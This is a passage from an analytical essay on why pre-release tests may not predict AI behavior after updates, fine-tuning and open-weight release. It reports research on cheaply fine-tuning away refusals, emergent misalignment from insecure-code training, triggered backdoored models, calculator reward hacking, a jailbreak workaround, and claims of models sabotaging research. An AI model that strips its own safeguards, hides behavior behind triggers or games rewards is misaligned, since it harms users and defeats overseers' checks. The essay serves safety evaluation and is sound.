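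xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement carried by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk's own explanation was different. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model. Both could be partly right, since one model may respond harmlessly to an instruction that makes another abusive. A developer that wants to forecast the effect of a new instruction therefore has to test it with the particular model that will receive it.

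The May incident also weakens the idea that a host can simply keep a system's conditions constant. xAI had the authority to update the prompt and a procedure for doing so, but someone bypassed the procedure. A customer who relies on a provider's promise not to change the prompt is also relying on the provider to control its own staff.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A gradual loss of quality is harder to identify than conspicuous failures like the Grok incidents, even for the company that causes it. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

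| Change | In force | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn, making the agent forgetful |
| Prompt limited most final replies to 100 words, and text between tool calls to 25 | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordiness | Coding quality fell |

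At least one of these changes affected Opus 4.6 on about 41 of 47 days. None of them altered the weights or applied to developers using the model through Anthropic's API. Two people testing Opus 4.6 on the same afternoon, one through the API and one through an affected product, could therefore have reached different conclusions.

Anthropic had predicted fairly accurately from its tests that the first change would bring slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. It also told users about the change. But it misjudged how much they would mind, and a better forecast of the model's behavior would not have fixed that mistake.

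Tests did miss the problems with the other two changes at first. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it, and finding the cause took more than a week. The word limits went through weeks of testing without any sign of harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop.

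Anthropic could see far more of what was happening than its users could, but it had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual ones. It credits users who sent in reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It will also add waiting periods for changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence, and release those changes gradually.

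### How much behavior varies under one model name

These incidents attracted attention, so they can't show how much a hosted model normally changes. But Chen, Zaharia and Zou examined ChatGPT in 2023 and found that its responses to various prompts had changed, some for the better and some for the worse. The law firm Foley, writing about the paper, quotes their conclusion that the same service can change substantially in a fairly short time and needs continuous monitoring.

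Williams and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in their study of ChatGPT. They tracked the weekly rates of their 20 kinds of misbehavior while each model was in service, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations, and compared this variation with the change from one model to the next. They excluded GPT-5.4 because their data covered too little of its time in service. For the median kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's service than between successive models. Among the quarter of cases with the largest changes, the rate varied more between models, so replacing the model still produced the biggest jumps.

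The study can't establish that OpenAI's adjustments matter more than its new models, because OpenAI was changing system prompts and other settings during the same weeks that users were changing what they asked. Some of the variation is also probably due to chance. The sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations covers a little over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. If the weekly figures come from that sample, a misbehavior that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice in a typical week, and its measured rate could easily double by chance.

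Whatever the cause, the researchers now suspect that their forecasts would have been better if they had used only the most recent conversations, instead of taking them from a long period to get broad coverage.

In one harmless case, OpenAI could identify the adjustment responsible. Its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped while the model was still in service.

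A forecaster who knew only GPT-5.4's past behavior would have missed the drop in goblin mentions. Someone who also knew that OpenAI was about to retire the Nerdy personality could have predicted the drop and its rough size. If Nerdy's users had gone back to the ordinary personality, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. An update therefore makes a forecast wrong only when the forecaster hasn't allowed for it, and the developer is usually in the best position to do so.

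### What version pinning keeps fixed

Customers who build products on a hosted model can often protect themselves from updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a specific numbered or dated release instead of the newest one. Their tests then apply to the same weights until the provider retires that release.

Pinning a model's weights does not stop the provider from changing the software that runs it. Anthropic had previously emphasized that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number (Willison, 2025). Even so, a faulty update to the software running Claude Opus 4.1 made its answers to some requests worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Some replies were malformed, and some attempts to use tools failed. A customer who had pinned Opus 4.1 could still have had these problems, even though the weights stayed the same.

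Customers also have trouble telling which part of a service has changed. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, whose online profile lists past contract work for Anthropic, accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time" but had limited some research skills when training Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). A user could look for the effect of that training by giving the same tasks to Fable 5.2 and to an older pinned model. The claim about serving time is harder to check from outside because only Anthropic can run the weights on other software.

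### A file that stays the same

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can repeat earlier tests on the same weights. The publisher can post the weights with a checksum, a short code computed from the files' contents. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the checksum. A researcher who downloads the files in 2031 can compute the checksum again, confirm that the weights match those evaluators tested in 2026, and rerun the tests.

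The researcher can also run tests that nobody had thought of in 2026, which is a considerable advantage over hosted models. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it launched its April 2025 update, and outside researchers who have since designed good ones can't run them on that version unless OpenAI gives them access. If those weights had been public, researchers could still study how bad the flattery was, which kinds of questions brought it out, and whether a test available at the time would have caught it.

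The file does not change, but people can make modified versions of it, and a forecast that is good for the original may be poor for those versions. Even a copy compressed by rounding the weights to save memory has different weights and needs its own tests. The software that runs the file can also change, as it did with Opus 4.1, although a researcher who keeps the old software and settings can rule this out as a cause of changed behavior.

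Publishing the file lets anyone keep *S* constant in the forecast *r*(*S*, *D*), but the file doesn't determine how people use it, so *D* may change by next year and differ from one machine to another.

So the fixed file is a good answer to premise 2 for conditional forecasts that specify the weights, software and prompts. For rate forecasts, it removes only one of the two sources of error.

### Stating the changes in advance

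A developer that wants to keep improving its model can also answer the objection by committing in advance to the kinds of change it will make and the tests each change must pass. The forecast must then hold for every version *S*′ that meets those terms, meaning that *r*(*S*′, *D*) stays below a stated limit for each one, not just for the system *S* that evaluators saw.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts such commitments for medical devices that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally evaluates a device once and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that needs to change its device generally has to make another submission. This process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined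 change control plan, which a manufacturer submits along with the device. The agency announced final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

According to Healthcare Dive's summary, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes, which should be specific enough to test. The second is a protocol for deciding whether the device remains safe and effective after each change. The third assesses the plan's benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

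Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could look like this:

1. The company may retrain the software on images from new models of scanner. It may not change what the software looks for.
2. Before releasing a retrained version, the company runs it on 2,000 scans that it has never used in training. The new version must find at least 92% of the strokes and must not fall more than one percentage point below the version that the FDA authorized.
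3. Retraining might make the software worse on older scanners, so the company reports results for each type of scanner and withholds the update if any of them falls below the limit.

In step 2, the company compares each update with the authorized version to catch gradual losses. If it compared each update only with the one before, five successive one-point losses could add up to five points without any update failing the test.

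The FDA reviews each planned change along with the device. If it finds faults in the plan that the manufacturer doesn't fix, it may authorize the device on condition that the manufacturer withdraws the plan, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The changes must follow the plan and stay within the device's intended use. If the stroke company wanted its software to look for tumors as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

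A plan of this kind is only as reliable as its tests, which become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a version below the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans for each.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

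### Whether a plan could cover a general-purpose model

The stroke software has one purpose, and its maker can collect scans that represent that purpose. The maker would need permission to add a new use, but people can put a general-purpose chatbot to new uses without anyone's approval. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

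The GPT-4o update would probably also have passed under a plan written at the time. OpenAI would presumably have specified the tests it already had, and the update did well on those. The plan might even have made matters worse by giving the company a formal reason to disregard the testers who thought the model felt off.

Training aimed at one behavior can also affect others. OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors only when training the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies that didn't use it. A plan that permitted "changes to the Nerdy personality only" would have described OpenAI's intent but not the training's actual effect on the model.

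Plans look more workable for changes that don't alter the model's weights. A provider could state that it may switch the default reasoning effort between medium and high, and publish separate test results for each. It could also promise to replay 100,000 recent conversations before changing a system prompt, and to make the change only if every listed kind of misbehavior stays under a published limit. If Anthropic had required changes to Claude Code's prompt to pass its broader set of tests, it might well have caught the harmful word limits before April 16.

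Such a provider would still have to measure the model's behavior after each change. With a limit of 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed OpenAI's simulation, but its actual rate after release was 3.5 times the limit. A plan should therefore state which results before release would let the provider proceed and which results after release would make it undo a change.

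A plan for a particular product would be the closest match to the FDA's arrangement. A bank's customer-service agent, for example, has a stated purpose, a known set of tools and a supply of past conversations to test it on. The bank could list the changes it expects to make to the agent's prompt and tools, and forecast the agent's behavior across all of them. If the bank rents the underlying model, it would also need the provider to keep the pinned version available and give notice before changing the software that runs the model.

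## What later fine-tuning does to tested behavior

A bank can plan its own changes to an agent, and a provider can publish limits on its updates, but neither can plan what other people do with downloaded weights. Many of those people fine-tune the model, and some publish the result for others to use. Premise 2, that systems change after release, is therefore hard to dispute for models with downloadable weights. How much the changes reduce a forecast's accuracy depends on what the evaluators measured.

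### Refusals, conduct and ability

Suppose evaluators find that a new model refuses 99% of requests for working malware, gives honest and harmless answers to everyday questions about money and health, and can't break into a well-defended network even when it tries. A small company then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old customer emails so that it will write in the company's style. The company should test the refusals again before relying on them. The model's general conduct has probably stayed much the same, although researchers have found some alarming exceptions. Its ability to break into networks has probably changed little, because customer emails contain almost nothing about hacking.

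Evaluators can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained the model further, and it then scored higher than human experts. Some of the gain came from added biology material, but a forecast based on the zero would still have been badly wrong about any copy whose owner had trained away the refusals.

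### How easily refusals disappear

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, made this problem widely known in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Harmless training also weakened refusals, but less. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with 16.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%.

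Those models are out of date, but larger and newer ones have the same weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its score on a general science test. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, without its safety restrictions. The model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

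Abilities survive fine-tuning because it mostly changes which ones a model uses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Developers usually teach refusals by fine-tuning too, so someone else can later remove them by fine-tuning the model again, leaving it about as capable as before.

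Losing safeguards matters more in a larger model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares the biochemical and hacking abilities of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with and without their safeguards, across sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and finds that the difference widens as the models grow. A small model without refusals will answer a dangerous question, but its answer is unlikely to be much use. A forecast that relies on refusals therefore leaves out much more of what a large model could do without them.

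### Narrow training with wide effects

Refusals are an obvious thing to recheck, but in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

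The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers chose partly for the interesting answers they drew. On a wider set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect also varied in size between models, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct were among the most affected.

The effect depended on the context of the flawed code as well as the code itself. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehavior did not appear. Anyone forecasting the result from the training data would have needed to notice the difference in the requests, because the code was the same. A similar but harmless problem occurred when mentions of goblins spread beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality.

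Two other results show that such changes can be hard to catch. The models trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them, so an evaluator who rechecked only the refusals could have missed the change. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. These models misbehaved on other tasks only when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

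Later studies found the effect with other data and in much smaller models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a pattern in a model's internal activity accompanied the misbehavior, and that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's good conduct.

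All of these experiments used data that was bad in some way, so they give little reason to expect that fine-tuning on 5,000 polite customer emails will produce a model that writes in favor of enslaving people. They do give the company a reason to test the fine-tuned model on more than emails, especially if the old emails contained a lot of misleading sales talk.

### What public derivatives are like

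People publish derivatives for many purposes, and most have no interest in removing safeguards. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public derivatives of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They chose a varied, well-documented handful from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The handful included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. They compared each derivative with its original model on 15 public benchmarks.

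The table shows how six of the derivatives changed, in percentage points. A plus sign always means an improvement.

| Derivative | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on hacking requests | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama: code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama: CyberXP Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
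| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Fine-tuning made some of these models less safe and others safer. Qwen3-1.7B-FC became much safer on harmful requests, but it also refused far more harmless ones, so a customer might not consider it an improvement. General ability fell in all 12 models that Han and Takahashi counted as fine-tuned versions, by an average of about nine points in each family. A forecast that assumes the derivative is as able as the original would therefore overestimate its ability. That error is on the safe side if the forecast concerns danger, but not if a business is relying on the derivative to answer questions as accurately as the original did.

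Han and Takahashi's eight Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on hacking requests. One of the eight is Meta's base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The tested model was built from it, so its losses don't show the effect of later fine-tuning. Without it, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points. Most of the remaining loss on harmful requests comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. The four Qwen models gained an average of 0.7 points on harmful requests but lost 20.1 on answering harmless ones.

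The makers' descriptions of their derivatives were not much help in predicting these changes. One Llama derivative that its maker had modified to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, far less than Aegis-SFT-DPO. Han and Takahashi also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's internal representation of refusal, and found that this was only weakly related to the change in its scores. Their sample is small, hand-picked and limited mainly to tiny models, so it can't show how common serious damage is, but it does support the case for testing each derivative separately.

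### Models advertised as having no safeguards

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and Stokel-Walker reported in November that many were still there. A label doesn't prove that a model's safeguards are gone, as the derivative that lost only 1.9 points illustrates, and several entries may be versions of the same model. The number is small compared with the millions of models that public repositories host, according to Toh and Jain, but a person who wants a model without safeguards needs only one that works well.

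Hugging Face can also roll back models to a limited extent. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. The maker still offered another version, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests.

One forecast becomes easier when a developer gives up control. The publisher of a popular open-weight model can predict with great confidence that somebody will soon post a version that rarely refuses. It is much harder to predict how many harmful requests will go to that version. Suppose the original complies with 0.3% of harmful requests and the derivative with 90%. If 1% of all harmful requests go to the derivative, the overall rate of compliance is

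0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.2%

which is four times the rate that evaluators found for the original. If the derivative receives 30% of the requests, the overall rate is about 27%. People who want harmful help have an obvious reason to choose the derivative, so the larger share is not far-fetched. The publisher could test both models perfectly and still not know which figure was closer.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

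Customers can also fine-tune some hosted models. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and Betley and colleagues used it to train GPT-4o on insecure code. Hosting a model therefore doesn't prevent this kind of change, but the provider knows far more about it, because it has the training examples, the resulting weights and usually some record of how the customer uses them. The provider can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and can shut the model down.

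Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect and revoke harmful fine-tuning on its own service, while the publisher of open weights can do neither. They are clearly right about revoking it, but detection is less certain. A provider that screens training data for hate speech or weapons would find nothing wrong with Alpaca, and probably nothing wrong with 6,000 pieces of slightly faulty code. It would have to test the fine-tuned model itself, including on subjects that the customer's data never mentions, and even those tests could miss behavior that appears only with a hidden trigger.

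The provider could still catch some failures after release by grading a sample of the derivative's replies, as in the alarm for calculator hacking, but it may not do so. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, for example, left out business traffic, which probably includes many fine-tuned models.

The evidence here supports premise 3 more strongly than the GPT-5.4 forecasts did, because the provider can keep a forecast true by refusing to serve a derivative that fails its tests. But a company that fine-tunes downloaded weights can test its own derivative, so the evidence doesn't show that only a provider can keep forecasts up to date. The original evaluators would find this harder, because they may never learn that the derivative exists.

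### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge is still in the model, a developer might do better to leave it out. A forecast that the model can't help with a certain kind of weapon might then hold for every derivative, even if nobody monitored or updated them. O'Brien and colleagues tried this approach with biology.

They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens, which are the short pieces of text that models process. Some models saw all the data and others a filtered version. The filter worked as follows:

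1. Another model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents about biology with possible uses in weapons.
2. A search flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter simply removed these, which cost it 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final one.
3. A milder filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in, so that the filter removed about 5%.

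The researchers erred on the side of removing too much. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that the training did.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless to know. Models can do well on such questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

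The researchers then trained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has, and a few hundred steps were usually enough to bring it back. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged.

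This supports a ceiling forecast for derivatives, but only if the forecast specifies a small amount of effort. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would probably cost about $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that someone who can manage 100 can probably manage thousands. They think getting good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. Their dataset belongs to a collection of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and data about real weapons might be harder to produce. They also acknowledge that other methods might recover more than theirs did.

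### When the knowledge comes back in the prompt

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text, so a forecast of its behavior has to specify its tools as well as its weights. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstracts, but none of the defenses withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

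The researchers reply that a person who can find the text with a search tool can also read it, so the model adds little. That seems right when a single abstract answers the question. A more capable model might combine 50 papers that its user could find but not understand, and the researchers' experiment doesn't test for this.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of behavior. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for conduct. A model can learn how a particular virus mutates only from the few documents that explain it, but it needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, developers can use filtering to make some forecasts of a model's abilities hold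 after later fine-tuning, but they will need another method for forecasts of its refusals and other conduct.

Teaching the models false biology didn't help either. The researchers expected it to work better than filtering alone, but it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Halving the biology data for gpt-oss

OpenAI used less thorough measures on gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material, as it had for GPT-4o, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general abilities that had trained on the full datasets. After they gave both models the same further training to stop them refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, so the halving had no substantial effect.

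This is weaker evidence than a comparison between two otherwise identical models, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that hid the effect. But the result isn't surprising. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer deletes half of all documents at random, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A filter designed to remove every document on a subject is much more likely to remove the fact. Wallace and colleagues also see a possible advantage. If the missing half made so little difference, training gpt-oss on more biology may not quickly improve it much either.

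### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing data from the training of a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more training. As this training progressed, the company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

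Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
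| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but their effect was modest compared with the improvement since Kimi K3. The score rose by 47.7 points and would have risen by 57.2 without the cuts, so they prevented about a sixth of the increase.

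This may have worked less well than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for several reasons. Moonshot started from a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, and removing data from later training could not remove that ability. Exploiting a software flaw also depends heavily on reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do as well as possible, and a useful coding model must be able to recognize memory errors. Facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from the rest of biology, although *Deep Ignorance* tested only simple questions about them.

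Moonshot says it aimed to keep its open weights from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at hacking. The 81% figure describes the model as released, and an owner who trained it on security tasks could presumably recover at least some of the difference. For an open-weight model, 90.5% is therefore a more cautious starting point than 81% for forecasting the ceiling.

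Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they would also need Moonshot's in-house test and the version trained without the cuts to repeat its comparison.

In an early independent test of refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the research organization FAR.AI report that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with nearly all of them after a simple workaround. The workaround didn't change the weights, so even an accurate refusal rate for the original weights applied only to direct requests. By November 11, a week after Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights, Stokel-Walker had also found a derivative on Hugging Face that its maker advertised as unrestricted.

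## Estimating the worst that a released model could be made to do

Moonshot could not know who would remove the safeguards from Kimi K3.1 Pro, or how. But a publisher can try to make a ceiling forecast, a prediction of the most that anyone will get out of its model after changing it. Such forecasts raise the most serious objection to premise 1, the claim that a test supports predictions only about the tested system in conditions like those of the test. If a forecast allows for every change that people can afford to make, it can hold without anyone controlling which changes they make.

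### A claim about every modification

Suppose a publisher predicts that no modification costing up to $1 million will bring its model to 60% on a certain test of laboratory skill. Let *m*(*S*) be the system that results from applying modification *m* to system *S*. The forecast is then:

for every *m* that costs at most *B*, capability of *m*(*S*) < *T*

Here *B* is the $1 million budget and *T* is the 60% threshold. *C*(*S*, *B*) is the highest capability anyone could reach within the budget, so the forecast is that *C*(*S*, *B*) < *T*.

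It is hard to show that this is true, because the best result the publisher's testers find is only a lower bound on *C*(*S*, *B*). If they try three methods and the resulting models score 41%, 48% and 63%, the forecast is false. If the third model scores 52% instead, the three attempts haven't disproved the forecast, but a fourth method might have reached 65%.

Che, Casper and colleagues observe in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that most risk evaluations only look for inputs that bring out harmful behavior and don't modify the model. The software described in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* does modify models, but only by fine-tuning them or suppressing their internal signal for refusal. Its datasets are small and may not reveal everything dangerous that a model can do.

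Testers therefore need some reason to think that the methods they didn't try would do little better. It helps if the testers are more skilled than the attackers they worry about, if their best result is far below the threshold, if extra effort has stopped improving the results, or if they know why the model keeps failing. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b offers some evidence of each kind.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

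Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialized data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI did the training itself, using the same software as for its own reasoning models. Few attackers with that budget would have better tools, so OpenAI's best result is probably closer to the maximum an attacker could reach than an ordinary evaluator's would be.

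The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI had already judged that o3, one of its hosted models, was below High. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below High too.

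The biology training rewarded gpt-oss for complying with requests and for using a web browser well. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They compared the trained model with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The version of o3 in these tests did not refuse harmful requests.

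| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (unwritten laboratory know-how) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
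| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored a little below o3 on OpenAI's own tests. On four further tests that the nonprofit SecureBio helped to run, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It isn't clear how far below High the model was. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology.

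The researchers had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer. This brought no further improvement, which is some evidence that extra effort had stopped helping. Even with the targeted training, gpt-oss did not match human experts at debugging protocols.

### Why hacking barely improved

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks that required a long chain of steps. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero. Three other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

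The explanation for this is more useful to a forecaster than the scores. According to Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, or gave up too early on promising approaches, and rarely because it lacked hacking knowledge. It had already received a great deal of general training in these skills, so a little more training on security puzzles was unlikely to fix the problems. The same reasoning applies to many kinds of hacking-specific training that OpenAI never tried. It is less reassuring about better scaffolds, which can sometimes make up for these failings.

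An attacker can also try again after failing. From a curve fitted to the scores, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. If a model has a 1-in-200 chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 367 attempts is 1 − 0.995³⁶⁷, or about 84%. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. A ceiling forecast for hacking should therefore include the number of attempts allowed, as well as the amount of training.

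### What the limits of the study do to its conclusion

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the true ceiling could be higher than they found. Their datasets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were basic. They also did not add back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

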